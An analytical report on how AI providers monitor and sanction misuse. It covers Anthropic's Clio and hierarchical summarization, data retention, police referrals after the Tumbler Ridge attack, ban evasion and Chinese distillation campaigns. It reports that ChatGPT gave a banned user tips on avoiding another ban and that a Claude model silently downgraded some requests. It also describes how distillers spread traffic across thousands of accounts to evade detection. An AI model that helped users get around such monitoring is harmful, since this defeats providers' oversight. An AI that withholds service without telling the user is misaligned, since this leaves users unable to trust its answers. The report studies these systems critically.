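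These figures are not true recall and precision, because the researchers treated Claude's ratings as correct and some conversations in the two groups may not have broken any rule. The classifiers also date from 2024. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that a provider's detection can vary by subject. The false alarms over CVs would have mostly affected people looking for work.

Clio can't find an isolated extreme case, because it needs many similar conversations to form a group. It also can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically on the basis of Clio's groups, since an innocent conversation can be grouped with harmful ones.

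Hierarchical summarization, Anthropic's other system, usually follows one user over time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked for Claude's "computer use" feature, which lets the model operate a computer. A model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), into a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, from which a model writes a report on the user's overall activity, rates its harmfulness and cites the interactions that support the rating. Reviewers read the report, the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's prompts.

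The researchers' example is a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A single request to click a button on a website could be part of an ordinary software test, and only the repetition reveals the fraud. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions had not explicitly mentioned them.

Members of Anthropic's safety team judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These are good results for the summaries, but they don't show whether the system rates users correctly. The researchers published no recall or precision for that step.

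### Account behaviour, investigators and tips

Providers also look at patterns of behaviour across an account. Microsoft's system scores customers on how often harmful content appears in their traffic, how severe it is and whether the behaviour seems intentional, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards. Anthropic compares accounts with typical usage and looks for unusual spikes in activity. These signals work on large volumes of traffic and may catch automated abuse or a stolen login, but they are weak evidence of motive, since a sudden spike may come from a spammer or from a company that has just launched a product.

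Investigators handle the cases that automated systems miss or can't resolve. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic lists four sources of leads: detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Its staff also monitor social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and compare what they find with activity on Claude. This lets them connect a harmless-looking account to a crime committed elsewhere, which no classifier could do from the text of a chat.

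Investigations are slow and selective. The cases investigators open depend partly on who sends them tips, and fraud victims often do not know that a model helped write the message. Two groups misusing a model in the same way can face very different chances of detection if a security company is tracking only one of them.

### Detection through the API

A provider may have less information for detecting violations through its API than in its own app, because another company handles the users, the provider has agreed not to store anything, or a cloud company runs the service.

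An end-user identifier is a code that an API customer attaches to each request to show which requests come from the same person. Without one, a persistent abuser among a tutoring app's 10,000 users can go unnoticed, or the abuse can count against every user. The code can be a scrambled account number, which lets the provider group one person's requests without learning the person's name. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered a field for such a code in their APIs. If the customer fills it in, the provider can point the customer to the user responsible. The identifier is only as reliable as the customer's registration system, and it doesn't connect a person's activity across different apps.

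Microsoft's healthcare agent service, which organisations use to build medical chatbots, automatically blocks an end user who sends several problematic prompts in a short time. The organisation can see who has been blocked and can unblock them.

More often, providers make the customer responsible by contract. OpenAI requires customers who have opted out of normal storage to ensure that their users follow its policies. Microsoft asks for a similar promise on its form for reducing monitoring. In *Regarding Azure OpenAI service optout form*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Eight (2025) quoted the promise to implement "systems and measures" and asked what these should be. One customer's question is weak evidence, but the wording gives customers wide latitude, so some may build a serious moderation team while others do nothing beyond signing the form.

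Providers can enforce these duties by acting against the customer's whole organisation. Microsoft may throttle or suspend an account or subscription after severe or repeated abuse, and Google Cloud may suspend a customer's access to its AI platform or to its cloud services generally. This gives customers a strong reason to police their users, but it also means that innocent end users can lose a service because of another user's violations.

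### Zero data retention

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but it is much harder to review past activity. OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that its existing systems for these customers evaluated each interaction individually. Related questions that would stand out in a stored history are therefore checked only as separate requests.

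Anthropic's zero-retention agreements let it keep slightly more data. It retains the results of its safety classifiers, so it can count how often a customer is flagged, and it may store content where it needs to combat misuse. But it does not keep prompts that no classifier flagged, and systems that summarise many conversations are meant largely to find misuse in those prompts. When Anthropic ran Clio for safety investigations in 2024, it included some API traffic but excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

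Anthropic now requires prompts and answers for its most capable models to be stored for at least 30 days on every platform. *Covered Models* lists six models under this rule, starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic says some misuse is detectable only across many requests. Older Claude models remain available without storage, so a customer's choice of model affects how much of its past activity Anthropic can examine.

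OpenAI kept zero retention but reserved the right to withdraw it for specific customers and models when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store and read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest customers but means that dishonest ones are warned too.

### What each provider keeps

The table shows the documented arrangements for the main services. A provider can only review data it has kept, but a company that stores more data doesn't necessarily examine it.

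| Service | What the provider keeps by default | How it monitors | What some customers can arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated checks, with human review of flagged activity | Removal of content from the logs, or zero retention, with OpenAI's approval |
| Claude apps, consumer plans | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; flagged chats for up to 2 years | Classifiers, summaries and human review | No zero retention |
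| Claude API | Prompts and answers for no more than 30 days on older models and at least 30 on Covered Models; flagged content for up to 2 years | Classifiers on all traffic; automated review of stored data for Covered Models | Zero retention on older models; customer-held storage for Covered Models |
| Gemini API and AI Studio | Prompts, context and answers for 55 days | Automated scans; manual review of suspicious projects | No exemption in the published guidelines |
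| Google Cloud, most Google models | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days | Classifiers, then possible human review | No prompt logging by default under a Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, newest Claude and GPT models | All prompts and answers for up to 30 days | Automated tools run by Google and the model's developer | Zero retention for some models, with the developer's approval |
| Microsoft Foundry, including OpenAI models | Flagged prompts and answers, when they need human review | AI review of samples by default; human review if necessary | No storage or human review, with Microsoft's approval |

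Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my organization's data?* to delete API content within 30 days by default, but states in *API and data retention* that it keeps no conversation content by default except for Covered Models. Both can be true, but they leave a customer unsure whether Anthropic keeps an ordinary prompt for up to 30 days or not at all. According to *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic also keeps consumers' flagged chats for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Records of a mistaken flag can therefore remain long after the user deletes the chat.

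Google's logging practices differ more between its own services than some competitors' practices differ from each other. Google says in its *Additional usage policies* that it keeps Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days. On Google Cloud, it logs prompts only after a classifier finds something suspicious, and by default it exempts customers with a Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms. Google could therefore have weeks of evidence about a small developer and none about a large company that made the same requests. The classifiers still run for exempt customers, but reviewers lack the record they would need to check a flag.

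Google has special rules for a version of Gemini 4 Argon that is more permissive about cybersecurity. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days, even for customers with a Master Agreement. It keeps the logs inside the customer's environment and doesn't let its staff read these customers' logs, but software can still analyse them for patterns of use.

Microsoft tells customers who have arranged for modified monitoring, which involves less human review, that detection "may be less accurate." If its automated review finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask these customers to turn human review back on, and may limit their access if they don't.

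Buying through a cloud company can also change who does the monitoring. When a customer uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI doesn't have access to the prompts and answers, so it can't use them to connect a suspicious ChatGPT account with the same person's activity on Azure. Anthropic processes the data itself when customers use Claude on the same Microsoft platform, but Amazon processes it on Bedrock, and Google processes it for the Google-managed version of Claude.

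Google's and Anthropic's documents on Claude at Google Cloud are hard to reconcile. Google Cloud says customers must enable data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, but Anthropic says the stored data stays in the cloud provider's environment. Google also mentions automated tools run by the models' developers, so perhaps Anthropic's software examines the data there without copying it. Customers can't tell from these documents which company would notice a violation first, or whether either would tell the other.

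### Privacy

Many business customers object that they can't let an AI company store their data. A bank or hospital may have promised its clients that nobody else will keep their records, and the law may restrict who can read them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analysis for corporate customers, pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. It also objected that Anthropic alone decides what the safeguards cover and how sensitive they are, without any real public governance.

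Anthropic replied that storage was "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, particularly if competitors didn't follow, which makes its claim more credible than if it made money from storage. OpenAI agrees that some risks appear only over time, but disputes that its staff need access to the content. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns in data that the customer stores or holds the encryption keys to. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected violation. Its API documentation now includes the system as an option.

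In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, designed with more than 100 companies, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, where automated systems look for signs of serious misuse, such as cyberattacks and stolen logins. Flags go to the customer's own staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successors.

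Both systems improve on checking each request alone, but both make it harder for the provider to confirm a violation. OpenAI can act on a signal without being able to read the conversation behind it, so it has to rely on its software unless the customer chooses to share the evidence. Anthropic's approach suits stolen logins, where the customer is the victim and wants to know. It works much less well when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the people who review the flag work for that customer.

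They also make it harder to estimate how common violations are, because nobody at the provider can read a random sample of these customers' conversations or check the accuracy of a program that labels those conversations inside the customer's storage.

When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, the system discards small groups of conversations and has a model remove any summary that contains private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final groups. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how a deliberate attack could extract private information from this kind of summary. For enforcement, Anthropic leaves out the minimum group size and the final privacy check because it needs to trace the results to particular accounts. The audit therefore doesn't cover enforcement, where privacy depends on letting only a few authorised employees see the results.

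Consumers have less say over whether providers keep their data. OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible businesses and API customers, and its zero-retention controls don't cover the Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans. Anthropic doesn't offer zero retention on its consumer plans either, so someone who asks Claude a medical question at home can't negotiate the protection that a hospital can get.

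## Choosing a sanction and deciding when to tell the police

A provider that finds a violation can do anything from blocking one answer to permanently closing the account. Software applies most mild sanctions within seconds, while staff usually decide on severe ones. Telling the police is a separate decision, because its purpose is to protect other people rather than to enforce a contract with the user.

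### From a blocked answer to a ban

The table lists the possible responses from mildest to most serious, with examples from OpenAI and Anthropic. The last is a referral to the police or another authority.

| Response | What the user experiences | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or altered answer | A refusal, or a safer answer than the one requested | The model or a classifier |
| Reduced service | A less capable model answers, or the usual one gives less detail | Usually a classifier |
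| Ended chat | The conversation closes | The model or other software |
| Warning or throttling | A notice, or tighter limits on use | The provider, at its discretion |
| Temporary pause | No access for a while | OpenAI, after ending several chats over violence |
| Ban | No account | For violence at OpenAI, trained reviewers |
| Referral | Possibly a visit from the police | At OpenAI, staff who investigate further, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases |

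A provider doesn't have to apply these sanctions in order. Anthropic's policy lets the company choose any sanction up to termination for any suspected violation. OpenAI has a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to help commit violence. When it decides to ban someone, it aims to revoke their access immediately and close their other accounts.

OpenAI announced some of the milder responses only in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not defined these warning signs or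 published how many chats it had ended or how many accounts it had paused or banned. Outsiders therefore can't tell how OpenAI distinguishes users who dwell on violence, who may get a pause, from those who plan it, who may get a ban.

Waiting for several ended chats before acting against a user protects innocent people less than it seems to, because classifiers don't make mistakes at random. If the software wrongly ended one innocent chat in 100 at random, the chance of it ending three in a row would be one in a million. But a crime novelist who sets off a classifier once will probably set it off again, so the third ended chat adds little evidence to the first.

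OpenAI also treats teenagers more strictly than adults. It is limiting the practical information about weapons that they can get, even when nothing suggests violent intent. Since July 2026 it has told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. Age is a relevant difference, so this isn't inconsistent in itself. However, OpenAI uses software to predict who is under 18, and it gave no figure for how many adults the software misclassifies. Misclassified adults can lift the restrictions by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company.

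### Reduced service without notice

Users can't object to a sanction they don't know about. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, according to the card, Fable 5 could silently downgrade requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model.

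AI researchers protested, and Anthropic changed course the next day. It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, an older model, and that API customers would get a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and the company apologised.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself, partly because its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems and partly, it said, for national security. The change therefore didn't answer critics who objected to the restriction as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that if the aim was to slow AI that improves itself, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI development and let everyone else have access.

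Secrecy makes a restriction harder to evade, because adversaries can learn from a visible block which wording to avoid, and people who know they have received a weaker answer will rephrase the question until they get a better one. But secrecy also affects people who have done nothing wrong. A researcher could have published test results for Fable 5 that partly measured another model, with no way of noticing the mistake. Anthropic said the restriction did not affect "the vast majority" of coding and machine-learning work, but nobody outside the company could have checked this while the downgrades were invisible. Now that the downgrades are visible, customers can at least count them.

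OpenAI's more cautious answers after warning signs raise the same problem if ChatGPT doesn't tell users that it is holding something back.

### Why a ban and a referral have different thresholds

A ban depends mainly on what the user has already done, while a referral to the police depends on what the user might do next. Someone who uses ChatGPT to write phishing emails deserves a ban but probably isn't about to hurt anyone. A user who confides a violent plan may be dangerous even without asking for help with it. OpenAI's reviewers look for both violations and signs of danger, and they send cases that suggest serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

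A mistaken police report is also harder to undo than a mistaken ban. A person who loses an account by mistake can appeal and get it back, but a provider can't undo a police raid or a night in jail, and it has no say in what the police do with its report.

A simple model shows what the disagreement over thresholds is about. Let p be the probability that a user will attack someone, B the expected benefit of reporting a real attacker (allowing for the chance that the police can't stop the attack), and C the harm done by reporting a harmless person. A referral is worthwhile if

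p × B > (1 − p) × C

If B is 500 times C, the provider should report anyone with more than about a 0.2% chance of attacking. If B is only 20 times C, the threshold rises to almost 5%. Two people who agree about what a chat reveals can still disagree about whether to call the police, because they value B and C differently. It's also very hard to tell from a chat whether someone's chance of attacking is 0.2% or 5%.

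### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, a former ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker killed their mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at a nearby secondary school, before dying by suicide. Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company handled the account in a February 26 letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not refer it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

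OpenAI had a system for recognising people who open new accounts after a ban for violence, but it failed to catch the attacker's second account. OpenAI found this account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared it with the police. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), which summarises another outlet's investigation, ChatGPT reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban.

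O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the referral criteria have become more flexible. The wording of the standard is almost the same, though. In June 2025 OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning, and it now looks for an imminent and credible risk. Under an earlier OpenAI statement, summarised by Gizmodo, reviewers could also report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI can evidently reach opposite decisions on the same account under very similar wording, so outsiders can't predict a decision from the published standard.

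OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account is also hard to test, because the company made it knowing what the user later did. A fairer check would be to remove the identifying details from the June 2025 file, mix it with files from harmless users, and have reviewers who don't recognise the case apply the new criteria to all of them. If most reviewers referred the June 2025 file and left most of the others alone, the new criteria would be an improvement.

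According to the letter, the work on the new criteria took place "several months ago", which must have been before the attack. The letter doesn't mention whether OpenAI reopened any cases already decided under the old criteria. Reopening them would have taken reviewers' time and meant reading old conversations again, but it would have been a chance to reconsider this account while its owner was still planning, or before the planning began.

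O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, work with the government on the referral criteria and improve its detection of returning users. It would also periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. The thresholds matter because better referral criteria don't help if no reviewer sees the account.

### What the lawsuits allege

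OpenAI has admitted that it banned the account and decided not to refer it to the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the community in April for not alerting them. 정 (2026), in the Korean legal column *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, warns that neither these facts nor the apology establishes that OpenAI is legally liable.

Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco in April. Another 30 followed in September, including claims by students and school staff for the psychological harm of living through the attack. On September 21, British Columbia's government sued OpenAI and Altman. The province wants compensation for what it spent after the attack, and it also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence.

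The victims and families make two main claims. One is that OpenAI negligently failed to report a danger it had detected. The other is that ChatGPT, especially the GPT-4o model, was a defective product whose design led it to accept and reinforce the user's violent thoughts.

The parties also dispute who made the decision. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the police before the company decided against it. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended a report and that management chose to impose only a ban. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved, and says the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher standard for a referral. The plaintiffs have yet to prove how specific the conversations were, who decided against a referral, or that a report would have prevented the attack.

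If the allegation about management is true, the outcome depended partly on who made the final decision, and another user's account with the same content might have led to a police referral. If OpenAI's version is true, reviewers correctly applied a flawed standard. The plaintiffs have asked for the internal records, which could show which version is true.

As 정 points out, OpenAI wrote its own threshold, so a case that falls below it doesn't prove that the company had no legal duty to report. The column recommends that companies settle in advance who makes these decisions and how they assess a threat's specificity, target and timing, then record their reasons and approvals in a form that nobody can alter later. An auditor could also use these records to check consistency by comparing the reasons given in similar cases.

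### Users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal described another group of users whom OpenAI had sanctioned but not reported to the authorities. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since summer 2025 how to make poisons or build biological weapons. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts, and it had no legal duty to report the incidents.

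Whether this was consistent with the decision on Tumbler Ridge depends on what these people wrote, which isn't public. Some may have been students, thriller writers or people testing the safeguards, and a request for a recipe doesn't include a victim's name or a date. Under a strict test of imminence, OpenAI could reasonably have decided not to report any of them. But its criteria became more flexible during this period, and the newer version doesn't require a user to mention a target or a date. OpenAI referred none of the hundreds of cases, and it would be useful to know how many it reviewed again after the change.

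Imminence is a poor test for deciding when to tell the police about slow plans. A person who wants to poison someone may ask for the recipe months before using it. If OpenAI detects the request, decides that no attack is imminent and bans the user, it no longer sees the person's conversations unless it catches them on another account, so it may not notice when the danger becomes imminent. As its detection improves, it will find such people earlier, when their plans look less imminent. Tumbler Ridge fits this pattern, since eight months passed between the ban and the attack.

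One answer is to give more weight to severity. A provider could refer a credible attempt to make a biological weapon even without a date, because so many people could die if it waited, but require stronger signs of imminence for a threat to punch a neighbour. This fits the formula above, in which a larger B lowers the probability at which a referral is worthwhile.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest in some of these cases, because reporting a user who had received a workable guide would have revealed that ChatGPT supplied it. Nothing in The Decoder's summary suggests that this affected the decisions, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to review them.

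### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests, or how many it had made in earlier quarters, so we can't tell from the number whether OpenAI has lowered its threshold since Tumbler Ridge. The company has promised a regular Community Safety Report, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these breakdowns.

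The number of cases that OpenAI considered and rejected would be just as useful. If it investigated 250 accounts in depth and referred 200, it reported most of the users who reached that stage, but if it investigated 20,000, its choice of those 200 deserves much more scrutiny.

OpenAI publishes precise counts for other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house, from January to June 2026. OpenAI sends these reports when it finds child sexual abuse material or child endangerment, and the centre reviews them and passes them to the police. One user can be the subject of several reports. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so they have less discretion over it than over violent threats.

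OpenAI also counts the requests that governments send it. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests for user data and disclosed data in one case. It could publish a similar short table for its own referrals to the police, showing how many cases it considered, how many it sent and what the police concluded.

OpenAI illustrated how referrals help by linking to a news report about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police allege that he spent about two months discussing with ChatGPT a plan to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Diário do Nordeste's *Homem é preso por planejar morte de filho para não pagar pensão* (2026) reports that he was arrested on June 19 and that his alleged motive was to avoid paying child support. According to Bahia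 Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho*, the arrest came one day before he intended to carry out the killing.

If the police are right, the referral may have saved a child's life. But it must have been made before July, so it isn't one of the 200 or more third-quarter referrals and can't show how good those were.

The man was released on August 13 after 54 days in detention, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reported that experts also questioned how far such messages can serve as evidence and stressed the need to examine the whole conversation. The same sentence can look different if it answers a question from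 the chatbot or continues a story that the chatbot began. OpenAI's reviewers see that context, so the police should also receive the chatbot's side of the conversation.

### Should providers report more people?

The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police can find out things a provider can't. They may know that the user owns a gun or has threatened the same person before, and they can visit the user in person. A provider that waits until the chat alone proves an imminent attack is trying to do the police's job with much less information. Public pressure is also mostly for a lower threshold. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reported that on December 3, 2026, a coalition called Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies, urging stronger safeguards against the use of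 chatbots to plan shootings.

The main argument against a lower threshold is that it would expose many more harmless people to the police. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts for violent content, and ten of their owners will go on to attack someone. Under a strict threshold, it refers 200 accounts, including four of the ten future attackers. Under a looser one, it refers 2,000, including eight. The provider would then report four more future attackers but also 1,796 more harmless people, or about 450 for each additional attacker. That is just about worthwhile if B is 500 times C, but clearly not if B is only 100 times C.

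Civil-liberties objections are mostly reasons to think that C is higher than it looks. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, including angry fantasies they will never act on. If they expect to be reported to the police, some will stop, including a few whom a chatbot might have talked out of violence. Police visits can go badly, particularly for people in a mental health crisis. A company can also read and report private conversations without the warrant that the police might have needed, and some of its users may live under governments that treat political dissent as a threat of violence.

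Reporting carries legal risks too. In South Korea, according to 정, no statute requires a private platform to report plots of ordinary violent crime, but a company that voluntarily hands over a user's conversations may have to prove that life or safety was urgently at stake. A company can therefore be accused of negligence if it stays silent and of violating privacy if it reports. A company that monitors chats may even take on more responsibility than one that doesn't, which creates a bad incentive not to monitor.

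A developer can also alert someone other than the police. OpenAI can notify parents when it detects that a teenager may be in acute distress, and in April 2026 it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. These alerts are gentler than a police report, but they can fail badly when the parent or contact is the intended victim, as the attacker's mother was in Tumbler Ridge.

A lower threshold for telling the police is easiest to defend when the user has named a target or seems to have a weapon, and when the police will start with discreet checks. It's much harder to defend for general violent talk, or when the provider knows nothing about how the local police will respond.

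### What other providers publish

OpenAI has at least published a general standard for referring users to the police. Anthropic also makes such referrals, but Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, found no published threshold for them. Anthropic's policies establish what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that fall just short of a referral.

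Two of Anthropic's referrals to the police became public in 2026. On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic alerted the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The user later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged.

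About six weeks later, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night wrote that she had a new gun. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that Anthropic's software flagged her chats and an employee read them before the company told the police. She now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a diary.

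Both messages named a target and mentioned a gun, so both referrals seem reasonable, whatever the users meant. But two cases are too few to establish consistency, especially since one involved a threat to Anthropic itself, and a company has an obvious reason to take threats to its own staff seriously. To find out whether Anthropic takes threats to strangers equally seriously, outsiders would need to know about similar messages that it read and decided not to report.

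Google's prohibited use policy and Meta's policy for Llama 4 list forbidden uses but set no threshold for calling the police. However, Meta couldn't apply such a threshold to people who run Llama on their own computers.

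## Keeping banned users from coming back

An acceptable use policy applies to a person or an organisation, but a ban only closes an account, so a banned user can return through another account until the provider connects the two. OpenAI failed to make that connection with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Anthropic tries to work out who is behind an abuse of Claude "where the evidence allows", but it cuts off access by banning the accounts involved. Returning through another account, known as ban evasion, also makes the same sanction unequal, because a person who loses their only account may lose years of chats, while an organisation with thousands of spare accounts is barely affected.

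Accounts and people don't match one to one. OpenAI intends each account for the individual who created it but also lets one person switch between several ChatGPT accounts, so two accounts on one phone aren't evidence of ban evasion. One account can also serve many people. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Closing such an account cuts off all the customers, and each can then look for another reseller.

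### How providers link accounts

A provider has to keep some data about people it has banned to recognise them if they return. Each way of linking a new account to a banned person has its own drawback.

| Link | Why it suggests one owner | How it can be wrong | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The same card pays for both accounts | Families and employers pay for several people | The provider keeps billing details after the ban |
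| Device | Both accounts sign in on the same machine | People share, sell and borrow computers | The provider can recognise the machine for years |
| Network | Both accounts connect from the same address | A university or mobile network may put thousands of people behind one address | The provider builds up a record of where people connect |
| Behaviour | The prompts, timing or pattern of use match | Colleagues do similar work, and many people copy the same published prompt | The provider analyses what people write and when |

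A single link between a new account and a banned one is usually weak evidence that the same person owns both. Suppose a million people open accounts in a month and 1,000 of them are returning after a ban. Half of those 1,000 connect from an address that a banned account used, but so do 2% of everyone else. The provider gets 500 correct matches and 19,980 wrong ones, so only 2.4% of its matches are correct. Suppose it also requires a matching device, which 300 of the 500 returning users have. If 1% of the wrongly matched people had one too, 60% of the remaining matches would be correct. But people who share a network often share a computer as well, so the second link adds less evidence than an unrelated one would. If 10% of the wrongly matched people had a matching device, only 13% of the remaining matches would be correct.

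OpenAI now bans linked accounts together. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, says these bans cover thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a sharp rise over the summer. Group bans are the only practical way to deal with a network that replaces accounts one by one. They also make mistakes more harmful, because one wrong link can get everyone in a student residence banned along with a network of fraudsters.

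### The distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, told a US Senate committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated distillation of their models by Chinese companies as a breach of their terms of service. Distillers need huge numbers of answers and therefore many accounts, so distillation campaigns offer the best evidence of how well bans keep an organisation out.

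In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges (a request and its answer) per account. An account making several hundred exchanges a day would reach that average within a day or two, which would mean Anthropic was catching accounts quickly, but one making 20 a day would take more than a month. The average therefore doesn't show how long detection took, though it makes it unlikely that most accounts ran at full speed for weeks. Use per account also varied widely. Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each.

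The number of days between an account's first violation and its ban would be a much better measure, and Anthropic could calculate it from its own records.

Anthropic's September report covers seven Chinese companies, including the three it had accused in February. Operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, ran the largest campaign. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to them between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

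We can't tell how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. A provider may deliberately wait, because an early ban on a few accounts warns the operators and reveals little about who they are. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. That should make the eventual ban more thorough, but the copying continues while investigators gather evidence.

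The table shows how differently the companies used their accounts, with the last column worked out from Anthropic's figures.

| Activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning for ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
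| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests for ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

A limit on each account's volume might have stopped Alibaba, but it would also have restricted the many programmers who send Claude more than six requests a day. In July, OpenAI faced a campaign spread even more thinly. According to 日本時事新聞, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts over two days to extract its models' hidden reasoning, or about four each. A provider can't find a campaign like this by looking for heavy users, so it has to notice that thousands of accounts are asking for the same thing.

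Bans evidently didn't keep these companies out. Moonshot went from 3.4 million exchanges in the campaign reported in February to over 23 million between May and July. DeepSeek went from about 150,000 to over 12.1 million in 14 days in July. Anthropic may also have become better at recognising these exchanges, so the real growth could be smaller. But Engadget's *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually* reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were already banning suspected distillers when DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, and distillation has continued despite those bans.

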